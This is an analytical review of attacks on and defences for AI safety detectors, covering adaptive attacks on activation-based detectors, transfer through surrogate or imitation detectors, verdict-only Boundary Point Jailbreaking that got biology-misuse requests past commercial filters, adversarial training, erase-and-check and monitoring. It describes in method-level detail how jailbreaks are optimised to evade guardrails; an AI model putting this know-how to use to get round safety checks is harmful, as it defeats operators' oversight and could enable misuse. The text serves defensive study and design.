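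A gradient search did far better here than it had against perplexity filters, possibly because evading the detector conflicts less with getting the model to comply. HiddenDetect, for example, measures how closely a prompt's activations resemble those that lead to a refusal. An attacker who reduces that resemblance evades the detector and probably also makes the model less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to detectors inspecting only one or a few layers, which leaves the attacker free to use the rest of the network.

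The paper's own detector, MTK, compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts at every layer of the model. It ranks the reference prompts by how close their activations are to the prompt's, and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt should stay close to harmless reference prompts throughout, while a jailbreak tends to start near the harmful ones and drift towards the harmless ones. A separate program, trained only on the rankings that harmless prompts produce, flags unusual sequences of rankings.

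MTK caught 76% of adapted attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. (The paper's abstract gives only the second figure.) Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% and 13% of attacks both worked and escaped. They calculate this by multiplying the share that worked by the share that the detector missed:

0.72 × (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.17

This is right only if the attacks that evade MTK are as likely to work as the others. On Llama 2, the two shares are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 24% of attacks both evading MTK and working. Even 24% is well below the figures for the other four detectors.

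The attack on MTK may not have been a strong test. MTK's score depends on rankings, which have no usable gradient, so the attack had to optimise a substitute that rewarded closeness to the harmless prompts and distance from the harmful ones. Athalye and colleagues found that image defences without usable gradients often looked strong until someone chose a better substitute. The comparison also uses only GCG, so it does not show how MTK would fare against a search that rewrites whole prompts.

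The paper's comparison also includes SelfDefend, which uses a separate language model to judge a prompt's text. SelfDefend caught 99% of GCG jailbreaks and flagged 4% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it also flagged 55% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. MTK caught 95% of them and flagged 2% of the prompts with alarming words, helped by having similar prompts among its harmless references. Zhang and colleagues left SelfDefend out of the comparison under adapted attacks, so their results do not show that reading activations is safer than reading text. MTK's figures also come from its own developers. DataSentinel's developers reported even better figures before Nasr and colleagues attacked it, so an operator should want to see an independent attack on MTK before relying on it.

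## What an attacker can do with a copy of a hidden detector

The fourth premise is that the attacker has the detector or a good enough substitute. Even if an operator doesn't name its detector, it may be using a public one, and an attacker who identifies it can download the same weights. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) treats such systems as white-box targets because documentation or other public information can reveal the detector. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites research on identifying a detector by querying the system it protects.

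If the weights are private, the attacker needs a surrogate. This can be a related public model, such as another company's detector for the same kind of attack. The attacker can also make one by sending the hidden detector many texts and training a model to give the same answers. The attacker then optimises an input against the surrogate and hopes it also works on the hidden detector.

### Why inputs transfer, and why only some of them do

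Carlini and Wagner note that an input that fools one model often fools another, even if the two were trained in different ways on different data. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) summarises several explanations from research on images, one of which is that different models tend to learn the same fragile regularities. For example, if most attacks in a public collection contain the word "ignore", detectors trained on that collection will probably all treat the word as a sign of an attack, so replacing it lowers the score on all of them.

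Another explanation is that the models' gradients are similar. Let h be the gradient of the hidden detector's score. If the attacker takes a small step of length s in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, the hidden detector's score changes by about

−s · |h| · cos θ

where |h| is the length of h and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the step works as well as if the attacker had the hidden weights. If cos θ is 0.5, the hidden score falls half as fast, and if it is 0, the step does nothing useful.

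Transfer is usually partial because each model has some weaknesses of its own, which come from its training data, size and random starting weights. A search against the surrogate exploits these as well as the weaknesses it shares with the hidden detector, but only the shared ones carry over.

The earlier two-number example shows how an attacker can allow for this. The protected model complies when 2a + b is at least 4. Suppose the surrogate flags an input when 2a − b exceeds 1, while the hidden detector flags it when 2a − 0.8b exceeds 1. The nearest input that works on the model and passes the surrogate, (1.25, 1.5), scores 1.3 on the hidden detector and is flagged. If the attacker instead aims for a lower surrogate score and goes a little farther, to (1, 2), the input scores only 0.4 on the hidden detector and passes. Aiming for a lower surrogate score doesn't help if the hidden detector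 flags every input that works on the model.

Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors of the kind that Metzen and colleagues had built, each on half of the MNIST data. They attacked one using only the weights of the other, the surrogate, and succeeded 84% of the time. When they optimised the images to fool the surrogate by a wider margin, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, with 28% more distortion. Secrecy added little protection to kernel density estimation, which had made white-box attacks noticeably harder. An attacker with 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded with no more distortion than an attacker with full access.

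These attackers knew the detector's design and had data of the same kind, which someone attacking a commercial detector may lack. Transfer between language models is also less consistent. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues optimised 10,000 suffixes against each of four small models to stop them refusing harmful requests. Suffixes optimised against Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. These tests measured the models' own refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors.

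### Using a related public detector

Hackett and colleagues tested whether a public detector can help an attacker evade a private one. Their target was Azure Prompt Shield, a Microsoft service that returns a verdict but no score. They used eight published methods that alter an attack a few words or characters at a time, starting with the words that most affect the verdict. Those words are hard to identify without scores, so the researchers ranked the words using a public detector from Protect AI, then tried the altered texts on Azure.

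Seven of the eight methods did better on 476 prompt injections when they used the public detector's rankings. Five improved by about 8 to 10 percentage points, one of them from 62% to 72%. Azure was a fairly weak target, since it missed about 41% of the unaltered injections.

The gains on jailbreaks were much smaller. Six of the eight methods improved, but there were only 78 jailbreaks and no method got more than three extra ones through. In one case the number that got past Azure rose from 9 to 12, which the paper reports as a 33% increase. Protect AI did not train this detector to recognise jailbreaks, which may explain why its rankings helped so little.

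The attack transferred only the rankings, so the attacker still had to try the altered texts on the live service. The success rates count every text that Azure let through, even if it no longer worked on a language model. Hackett and colleagues write that this needs more rigorous testing.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) measures how often complete adversarial texts transfer from one detector to another. The texts were optimised against small classifiers of toxic language and then given to Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's detector. Some of the small classifiers were trained to detect hate speech about demographic groups, which is also one of Llama Guard's categories. Of the texts that fooled these classifiers, 8% to 15% also changed Llama Guard's verdict from correct to wrong. Among toxic texts alone, the figure was 31% to 42%.

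For classifiers trained on rude and offensive comments, which Llama Guard's categories don't cover, the rate was only 1.8% to 3.1%. The paper concludes that transfer depends on the training data, not on the design of the models. This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Llama Guard recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in the second collection before the attack, so there were few correct verdicts for the attack to overturn.

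### Attacking a whole system through a stand-in

A real attacker usually has to get past several components at once. To test this, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a system to protect the open model Qwen3-14B. They used Google's smaller Gemma 2 9B, prompted with a few worked examples, as both the input and the output detector. This detector did better than the ready-made public ones they tried.

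They set the thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests, which they acknowledge is too many for most applications. With more practical thresholds, the detectors would have blocked fewer attacks.

At this strict setting, an ordinary attack that rephrased each request persuasively, with 40 tries per request, never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests. McKenzie and colleagues then attacked the components one at a time. They searched for one string that got requests past the input detector, and another that got replies past the output detector when the protected model repeated it. The attacker saw no scores but could tell which component had blocked each request, as users of Claude Opus 4's API could at the time. The best of four such attacks succeeded on 71% of requests.

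For the transfer test, McKenzie and colleagues built a stand-in system with Qwen3 as the detector and a much simpler prompt. They used its weights to optimise the two strings, then tried them on the Gemma system. The attack succeeded on 33% of requests, even though Qwen3 and Gemma come from different companies. The test somewhat favoured the attacker, because to save time they chose the best strings by checking them against the target's detectors separately. A real attacker would have to test combinations of strings on the whole system, which would take more queries.

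Optimising the strings separately sometimes produced ones that distracted the protected model from the request, so the staged attack did worse than the ordinary one when the detectors were removed. A joint objective would penalise such strings.

McKenzie and colleagues could not get a string at the start of a reply to transfer to the output detector. Their strings transferred only at the end, which is enough if the detector reads the whole reply before giving a verdict. A *streaming* detector, such as Anthropic's exchange detector, scores the reply as the model generates it, so it reads the harmful text before the string. McKenzie and colleagues therefore expect their transfer attack to fail against streaming detectors, although they didn't test one. With streaming, however, users may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the detector stops it, and could piece together several such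 beginnings.

### Training a surrogate on the detector's answers

An attacker with no suitable public model can try to train one. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to imitate the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report that the copies matched the originals' rules more than 92% of the time and that the queries cost less than $85.

The 92% figure comes from multiple-choice questions on nine philosophical and ethical topics, so it is weak evidence of which texts the original systems would block. Other results suggest the copies were less exact. Llama Guard gave ChatGPT's replies to a set of jailbreaks an average toxicity score of 0.025, and gave the replies from ChatGPT's copy an average of 0.201. The copies correctly told harmful prompts from harmless ones 84% to 90% of the time.

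It is also unclear how much the attacker learned from a detector. The attacker saw only each service's final output, which depends on the model's own refusals as well as any separate filter.

An attacker needs inputs that fool the copy to also fool the original. Agreement between the two on ordinary prompts doesn't show that they will, because an optimiser searches for inputs the copy gets wrong, and the original may classify those correctly. The paper's transfer test measures something else: whether a copy trained on jailbreaks can also recognise injections, and vice versa. The paper therefore shows that imitating a system's safety behaviour takes few resources, but not that the imitation is good enough to use in an attack.

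McKenzie and colleagues describe an attack by other researchers, called DualBreach, which trains a proxy for the detector and then optimises a prompt against the proxy and the protected model together.

Yao and colleagues suggest three defences against copying. An operator can look for sequences of queries that resemble probing, refuse to answer suspicious queries or answer them less precisely, and keep changing its policy so that the copy goes out of date.

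### Attacks that use only yes-or-no answers

An attacker may not need a copy of the detector. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, developed an automated attack that relies only on whether the detector flagged each query. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack found text that got a wide range of harmful requests past two of the strongest detectors in commercial use.

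The attack on Anthropic's detector for biological misuse, which was guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, took 660,000 queries and cost $330. The attack on OpenAI's input detector for GPT-5 took 800,000 queries and cost $210. A simple detector, made by prompting the small model GPT-4.1-nano, took only 25,000 to 30,000 queries to attack.

Davies and colleagues then asked both models biological misuse questions that the search had not used, and graded the answers by how many specific technical details they contained. Both models scored 0% without the attack. With it, GPT-5 averaged 75.6% and Claude averaged 25.5%, or 68% when the researchers used further prompting to draw out fuller answers. These averages exclude empty responses, so they overstate how reliably a single attempt works.

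Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had achieved this against their detectors. Anthropic added that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme.

The researchers optimised their text against the detector alone. To overcome the protected model's own refusals, they used a human-written jailbreak, and the optimised text had to be compatible with it. The companies had also exempted the researchers' accounts from bans. So many flagged queries would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

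The attack also required skill. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it and left important details out of the paper. Experienced engineers who tried to reproduce it from the paper had to do substantial research.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later tested the same attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using 25 harmful biology prompts and Anthropic's latest deployed detector. Between 92% and 100% of the attacks evaded the detector, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. Complex ciphers evaded it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the models' capability by about a third, and most other jailbreaks rarely evaded it. An attacker can therefore sometimes evade a good detector without getting much worse answers, contrary to what the earlier tests of disguised requests had suggested.

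UK AISI advises defenders to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a detector that judges each one separately is unlikely to stop this kind of attack.

### How much protection hidden weights give

Hiding a detector's weights makes an attacker send many more queries, but the queries are cheap. Zhan and colleagues had all the weights and could search in private. Nasr and colleagues, who had scores but no weights, typically needed a few dozen queries. Davies and colleagues, who saw only verdicts, needed tens of thousands for a simple detector and hundreds of thousands for the best ones. Each query to Anthropic's detector cost about a twentieth of a cent.

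These tests used different detectors, goals and search methods, so the differences between their results don't measure the value of secrecy precisely. Thapliyal's test on one small detector is a closer comparison, and in it an attacker who saw only scores did almost as well as one who had the weights. Weights may therefore help an attacker mainly by letting them compute scores. If so, a service that hides its weights but returns a score for every text loses much of the benefit of hiding them.

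The experiments in *STACK* show how much a stand-in can reduce an attacker's exposure. The attack on the target system itself took 507 hours of computing on H100s, which are high-end graphics processors. McKenzie and colleagues' reported settings imply that it also needed at least roughly 800,000 verdicts from the target's detectors. The transfer attack took 15 hours of computing, which the attacker could do in private, and then 40 queries for each harmful request, plus those needed to choose the strings. It succeeded less than half as often, but an operator would have been far less likely to notice it.

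Stand-ins have not yet worked this well against the best private detectors. Davies and colleagues knew of no transfer attack that had produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's or OpenAI's detectors. For now, an automated attack on these systems requires a very large number of queries, many of which will be flagged.

Suppose the detector flags half of 660,000 queries and the operator bans any account after 100 flags. The attacker would need about 3,300 accounts, which is a much bigger obstacle than $330. If the operator only blocks each flagged query and never looks for patterns, the attacker can send all the queries from one account.

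The attacker also has to do this work only once. Davies and colleagues optimised their text on a single question and it worked on many others, so anyone who obtained the text from one successful search could reuse it until the operator changed the detector enough to stop it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AISI researcher measures safeguards by how long it takes to attack them. Some have improved considerably by that measure, although all remain vulnerable.

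## Making the detector itself harder to fool

When anyone can download a detector, its developers can't rely on secrecy and have to make it withstand an attacker who can compute every score and gradient. They usually try *adversarial training*, which means training the detector on inputs optimised to fool it. Other methods change how the detector classifies text so that certain attacks provably cannot work.

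### Training on attacks that keep up with the detector

Let w be the detector's weights, and let L(w, x) be its loss on a text x, which is large when its verdict on x is wrong. Let S(x) be the set of texts into which an attacker could turn an attack x. Adversarial training looks for the weights that achieve

min over w [ average over attacks x of ( max over x′ in S(x) of L(w, x′) ) + average over harmless texts x of L(w, x) ]

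The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the version of each attack that gives the detector the highest loss, and the outer minimum is the training to reduce that loss. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies this to image detectors and describes it as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the loss and the defender changes the weights to lower it.

Training on a fixed list of attacks leaves out the inner maximisation of the min-max problem, which is the search for the input that best fools the current detector. The detector learns to flag those attacks, but the input that fools it best changes as its weights change, so the developer has to search for new attacks each time.

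In the earlier two-number example, the protected model complies when 2a + b is at least 4, the detector flags when 2a − b exceeds 1, and the nearest evading input is (1.25, 1.5). Suppose the developer adds that input to the training list and the rule becomes "flag when 2a − 0.8b exceeds 1". The detector now flags (1.25, 1.5), but an attacker who searches again finds (1.17, 1.67), which is only 4% farther from the start. With a fixed list, training would stop there. If the developer keeps searching and retraining, the rule might become "flag when 2a exceeds 1", which moves the nearest evading input out to (0.5, 3), and later "flag when 2a + b exceeds 1", which leaves no evading inputs. But retraining isn't guaranteed to move the rule in this direction, and the detector could learn to catch some evading inputs while starting to miss others.

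Developers can't compute the inner maximum exactly, so they approximate it, usually with a gradient search that takes many small steps. The detector therefore trains only on inputs that the simulated attacker finds. DataSentinel's simulated attacker, for example, always stated its command openly, and the detector later failed against better disguised commands.

### Two retraining experiments on images

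Two studies of image detectors put new attacks inside the training loop and reached opposite conclusions.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, studied a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the classifier's raw scores change. They replaced its statistical test with a small neural network that takes as input the image's scores and the average scores of its noisy copies. They then optimised adversarial images to produce scores like those of ordinary images, and almost all of these evaded detection.

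After training on the imitations, the network caught 63% of them. But when the attack also minimised the network's loss, the detection rate fell to 1.7%. Hosseini and colleagues then ran 25 rounds of retraining. In each round they attacked the current detector, then trained it on 1,000 of the new adversarial images and 1,000 harmless ones. The final detector caught 83% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of images newly optimised against it. Its threshold allowed it to flag 5% of harmless images, so it was less likely to flag a newly optimised attack than a harmless image.

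*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that treats the classifier's activations at several layers as the words of a sentence and classifies them with a small network originally designed for text. An attack with access to both networks cut the detection rate to 51%. Five passes of training on newly generated attacks then raised the rate to 96%.

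| | Hosseini and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector reads | Raw scores for the image and its noisy copies | Activations from several layers |
| Retraining | 25 rounds of five passes | Five passes |
| Steps in the attack | 50 | 20 |
| How the attack combined its aims | Weighted sum of the losses | Alternating steps |
| Attacked images that fooled the classifier | 100% | 61% |
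| Attacked images detected after retraining | 2.9% | 95.7% |

Both studies used CIFAR-10 and let the attack change each pixel by about 3% of its range, so their success rates can be compared. Hosseini and colleagues' attack had to produce a particular wrong label and always did. Wang and colleagues accepted any wrong label, an easier goal, but their attack succeeded only 61% of the time, and only 68% before any retraining. Their classifier had no defence of its own, so the attack's search was probably weak.

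One likely reason is that the attack alternated between targeting the classifier on odd-numbered steps and the detector on even-numbered steps, regardless of which one still needed fooling. The twentieth and last step therefore always targeted the detector, and may have pushed some images back to their correct label. The method of Bryniarski and colleagues, published two years earlier, avoids this by targeting whichever one still needs fooling at each step.

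Wang and colleagues also tried a combined attack but, unusually, took the sign of each gradient before weighting and combining the two. In both studies, the sign determines whether a pixel moves up or down. Hosseini and colleagues added the two gradients before taking the sign, so the steeper of the two weighted losses determined the direction at each pixel. In Wang and colleagues' method, if the detector has less than half the weight, the classifier's gradient determines the direction at every pixel where the two signs disagree. If the detector has more than half, its gradient does. The attack therefore can't follow the detector's gradient at some of these pixels and the classifier's at others, which an attack on both needs to do.

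The best evidence for the 2023 detector is that it still caught 93% of images when the attack ignored the classifier and targeted only the detector. That could be real robustness, or retraining may have left the detector with obfuscated gradients. The jump from 51% to 96% overstates the improvement. A measure that covers all thresholds rose only from 0.90 to 0.99, so part of the jump may reflect where the scores fell relative to one threshold.

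The 2023 detector may be harder to fool because it reads many layers, which give it more information than the final scores alone. Testing this would require attacking it with a search as strong as the one from 2019. For now, the earlier detector's failure is better established than the 2023 detector's success, because the 2019 attack produced images that beat both networks, while the 2023 attack only failed to find many.

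### Adversarial training on text, and whether size helps

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how adversarial training of text classifiers changes with computing power. They turned open language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families into classifiers by replacing the output layer and fine-tuning on 20,000 examples. They adversarially trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and comparing the lengths of two words.

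Howe and colleagues mainly attacked with GCG, using the classifier's weights to optimise a separate ten-token suffix for each text. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct verdict. In each round of training, they optimised suffixes for 200 new texts against the current classifier, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size, usually without reducing accuracy on clean texts.

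So adversarial training clearly works on text against the attack it uses. But attackers can also spend more, and their success rose smoothly with the computation they spent, even against the trained classifiers. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. If the attacker's requirement grows in proportion to

(training computation)^s

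then the two sides keep pace when s = 1. For every model size they plotted on the spam task, s was below 1, which favours the attacker. If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple the training to double the attacker's costs.

This compares how fast each side's computation grows rather than how much each uses in total. The defender trains the classifier once, while this attacker has to run a new attack for every text. On the spam task, Pythia classifiers were adversarially trained using 0.001% of the computation used to train the language model. An attack that used a tenth of that amount on a single text then succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% before. An attacker who finds one suffix that works on many texts would avoid most of this computation.

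Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on word lengths, size made no difference. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. Attacking them also took relatively more computation. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if this trend continues, but it would have to hold well beyond the models they tested.

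A classifier's robustness also depended heavily on the attacks it was trained against. Training on GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that doesn't use gradients. Training on random suffixes gave small models some protection against GCG, and larger models less. When the attacker moved the optimised string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness but small ones lost much of it. When the attacker put the string at the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness, although this test used only one training run per model.

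In the formula, S(x) contained only texts with a string added at the end, so an attacker could get around that by adding it at the start. But Howe and colleagues' attacker had to fool only the classifier, so attacking a whole application could be harder than these figures suggest.

### Fixed and evolving attacks on an agent

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) compared fixed and evolving attacks while training an agent to ignore prompt injections. The agent is the protected model rather than a detector, but the training problem is similar. The attacker is another language model that sees the agent's visible actions but not its weights and can revise its injections during a task.

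Training the agent on fixed templates cut the success rate of template attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%, but cut the adaptive attacker's success rate only from 41.3% to 31.0%. Training the agent alongside an attacker that was also learning brought the adaptive attacker's rate down to 25.8%. During this training, the agent also faced saved copies of earlier attackers so that it would still resist old attacks.

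The largest drop came afterwards, when fine-tuning on 5,760 demonstrations reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate to 0.2%. Most of the demonstrations showed stronger models completing tasks safely while under attack. In a matched comparison using the same agent, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time after fine-tuning on demonstrations collected under fixed attacks, but only 0.25% of the time when the demonstrations were collected under the evolved attackers.

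The 0.2% figure probably doesn't carry over to other attackers. In an outside test with adaptive attacks written by GPT-5.4, the success rate was 37.4% against the original agent, 15.8% after it trained alongside the attacker, and 14.1% after the demonstrations. The demonstrations had almost eliminated successful attacks by the researchers' own attacker, but made little difference to the GPT-5.4 attacks. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker and agent share a base model, and that a different kind of attacker could expose weaknesses theirs misses.

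### A guarantee against added text

Adversarial training doesn't rule out that a better search would find an input that fools the detector. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the search. Its method, *erase-and-check*, works with any detector. It runs the detector on the full prompt, then removes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each. It blocks the prompt if the detector flags any version.

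Suppose an attacker adds a six-token suffix to a harmful request. The version with six tokens removed is the original request, word for word. If the detector flags that request on its own, erase-and-check must block the attack, whatever the suffix contains. For any request x and any suffix s of at most d tokens,

probability that erase-and-check blocks x + s ≥ probability that the detector flags x

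This guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weights and unlimited computing power, because the suffix can't affect the check on the original request. A developer can therefore measure the guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks, by testing the detector on ordinary harmful requests. The rate was 92% on the 520 AdvBench requests with Llama 2 as the detector, and 100% on 120 of them with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose. Without erase-and-check, a GCG suffix of 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

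The guarantee covers only attacks that add a limited number of tokens to a request the detector already flags. An attacker who can write any text has little reason to stay within those limits, and the guarantee gives no protection if they reword the request, put it in code, or add one token more than the limit. It also doesn't cover an injection that looks like an ordinary office instruction, because the detector wouldn't flag that even without the added tokens.

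Extra checks also give harmless texts more chances to trigger a false alarm. To cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check makes 21 checks. If each one wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts, and the errors are independent, the share blocked is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^21 ≈ 10%

Shortening a text can also make it look more harmful. For example, cutting the end off "How do I kill a background process?" can leave "How do I kill".

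In tests, erase-and-check blocked fewer than 10% of harmless prompts, because the versions of each prompt share most of their words and the detector tends to make the same mistakes on all of them. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. Erase-and-check still blocked about 2% to 3% of harmless prompts, whereas Anthropic's latest system flagged 0.05% of real queries. The harmless prompts used to test erase-and-check were also easy ones that ChatGPT had written, such as a request to explain supply and demand.

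Broader guarantees take more computation. Erase-and-check needs about 1,800 checks to cover a single block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere in a 100-token text, because it has to check the text with each possible block removed. If those tokens can be scattered through the text, it has to try every combination, which means checking about 7 × 10^20 versions. When Kumar and colleagues tested the scattered case on prompts averaging about 15 tokens, allowing for six inserted tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on a high-end graphics processor.

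Faster versions of the method check only some of the shortened texts. One that checked a random 30% of them caught more than 90% of GCG suffixes up to 20 tokens long. These versions lose the guarantee, and the suffixes in the test were optimised against the plain detector rather than the faster versions.

### Randomised detectors and how to test them

*Randomised smoothing* is a common way to get guarantees for image classifiers. The classifier judges many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the majority verdict. A small change to the input hardly alters the range of noisy copies, so if the majority is large enough, no change below a certain size can overturn it.

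Kumar and colleagues calculated how well a majority vote over the shortened prompts, rather than noisy copies, would protect against suffixes. Each token the attacker adds creates one more version that contains part of the suffix, and the attacker wins once those versions outnumber the rest. If the method removes up to 20 tokens, the guarantee can cover a suffix of at most ten tokens, compared with 20 for erase-and-check. In return, a majority vote blocks far fewer harmless texts. If 21 independent checks are each wrong 0.5% of the time, the chance that 11 or more are wrong is negligible.

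Many randomised detectors have no guarantee of robustness, so developers have to test them by attacking them. An input optimised against one random draw may fail on the next and make the detector look more robust than it is. The tester therefore has to average the loss over many draws, as Carlini and Wagner did with the dropout detector.

Hosseini and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attack can change a detector's apparent robustness. At one noise level, with 5% false positives, the published statistical test caught 99.9% of images from an attack that ignored the noise, but only 48.8% when the attack averaged its loss over noisy copies. Their own neural network still caught 93.5% of those same images, which could have been mistaken for robustness. Fooling the network required both averaging and a loss that made the scores, with and without noise, imitate those of ordinary images.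 The network caught only 1.6% of the images from that attack.

The random version of erase-and-check probably has a similar weakness. If an attacker adds 20 tokens, only the version with all 20 removed is the original request, and a 30% sample includes that version 30% of the time. The method caught over 90% of attacks because a suffix usually stops fooling the classifier when part of it is removed. If an attacker could find a suffix that still worked after losing any number of tokens from its end, short of all of them, the detection rate would fall to about 30%.

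Testers also need to report an average over repeated submissions. Suppose a detector makes a fresh random choice for each submission and catches an attack 90% of the time. A test that submits the attack once will usually record a success for the defence. An attacker who submits the same text 22 times has a 90% chance of getting at least one copy through, although an operator who keeps logs could easily spot the repetition.

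## Designing a system whose detector may be known to the attacker

An operator who chooses a detector also chooses how much attackers can learn about it. Researchers disagree about how much a designer should rely on keeping the detector private.

### Whether a defence should depend on secrecy

Nasr and colleagues want developers to test defences against attackers who know the design. They cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and changing a stolen key is much easier than rebuilding a system.

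Jain and colleagues think this standard is too high for many uses. Their main example is ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI keeps secret, and they would judge a defence by how well it works while its important parts are hidden from the attacker. In Kerckhoffs's terms, they treat the detector's weights as the key.

A detector's weights make a poor secret key. An attacker can learn something about them from every verdict the detector gives, whereas a good cipher reveals nothing useful about its key. Other detectors trained on similar data also make similar mistakes. Changing the key means retraining the detector, and the new version may still miss some of the inputs the old one missed. Jain and colleagues note that attackers have broken image detectors both with and without access to the weights.

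An operator can satisfy both camps by testing the detector as if its weights were public and then keeping them private. The only real conflict is over a detector that fails that test but works well while its weights are hidden. Nasr and colleagues would call it broken, while Jain and colleagues would give it credit for the extra work it causes the attacker. For such a detector, the operator has to consider how likely the weights are to leak, how quickly it could replace the detector, and how much harm one successful attack would do.

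Publishing a detector can also help defenders. Nasr and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and make defences easy to query, because people still find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. McKenzie and colleagues built and published their own set of detectors partly because few people had tested the layered systems that companies use. But companies have reasons to be less open. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes Anthropic's first detectors of this kind, leaves out some details to protect the system.

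Public detectors also help small developers. A company of five people that sells an email assistant probably can't collect thousands of labelled attacks and train its own detector, so without a public one it might have none. Nasr and colleagues bypassed four detectors but still think detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attackers. It would be a mistake, though, to rely on a public detector alone to stop a stranger's email from giving access to the company's bank account.

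### Keeping attackers from a good copy

Keeping the weights private stops attackers from computing the detector's scores and gradients on their own machines, but they can still use a similar model instead. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise companies not to release models closely related to their detectors, either as open weights or through a *moderation API*, a service that classifies any text a customer sends. They also suggest training the detector on proprietary data or building it from an unpublished model.

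An operator who fine-tunes Meta's Prompt Guard probably gets limited protection, because the attacker can download the original model and test attacks on it. It isn't clear how different a detector has to be to stop attacks from transferring. In *STACK*, an attack transferred even between detectors from different companies.

The operator should also return only a verdict, because an attacker who sees scores needs far fewer queries. Hiding scores in a chat product doesn't help if the operator sells them through a moderation API that uses the same detector.

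An attacker can also learn from *which* component blocked a request. If one candidate string in 100 gets past the input detector and one in 100 gets past the output detector, an attacker who knows which detector objected can work on them separately, in about

100 + 100 = 200 tries

An attacker who only knows that something objected has to get both right at once, which takes about

100 × 100 = 10,000 tries

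This assumes that the two are independent and that the attacker has no other way to separate them, so the real difference is probably smaller.

Claude Opus 4's API disclosed which component had blocked a query. GPT-5 didn't, but users could infer it from successive queries. McKenzie and colleagues found weaknesses in both systems by attacking the components separately. They suggest having the protected model write the refusal even when a detector blocked the query, so that all refusals look alike. They also suggest running each query through every stage, even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage blocked it.

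These measures have drawbacks. The operator pays to process requests it has already decided to refuse, and loses some of the savings from running an expensive detector only on requests that a cheap one flags. If a detector checks the answer as the model generates it, cutting the answer off mid-sentence reveals that the detector flagged it. Legitimate users who get a vague refusal won't know whether to rephrase the question or complain. The measures also don't hinder an attacker with a private copy of the detector, who can see which texts it flags.

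### Monitoring repeated attempts

An attacker who uses the live system to search for an input that evades the detector usually triggers it many times before succeeding, so the operator can look for patterns across requests, as UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* recommends. Anthropic and OpenAI have also developed defences against the institute's particular attack.

Counting flags for each account can separate attackers from ordinary users much better than a single verdict. If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, someone who sends 1,000 of them will get an average of 0.5 flags. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting five or more is about 0.02%. An attacker with half their queries flagged will get five flags in about ten queries. An operator could therefore review accounts after five flags and affect very few ordinary users.

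False alarms from the same user aren't independent. A toxicologist may ask questions every day that resemble attacks, so the operator needs some way to clear such users. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, so the operator has to look for similar texts across accounts as well as count flags within each one.

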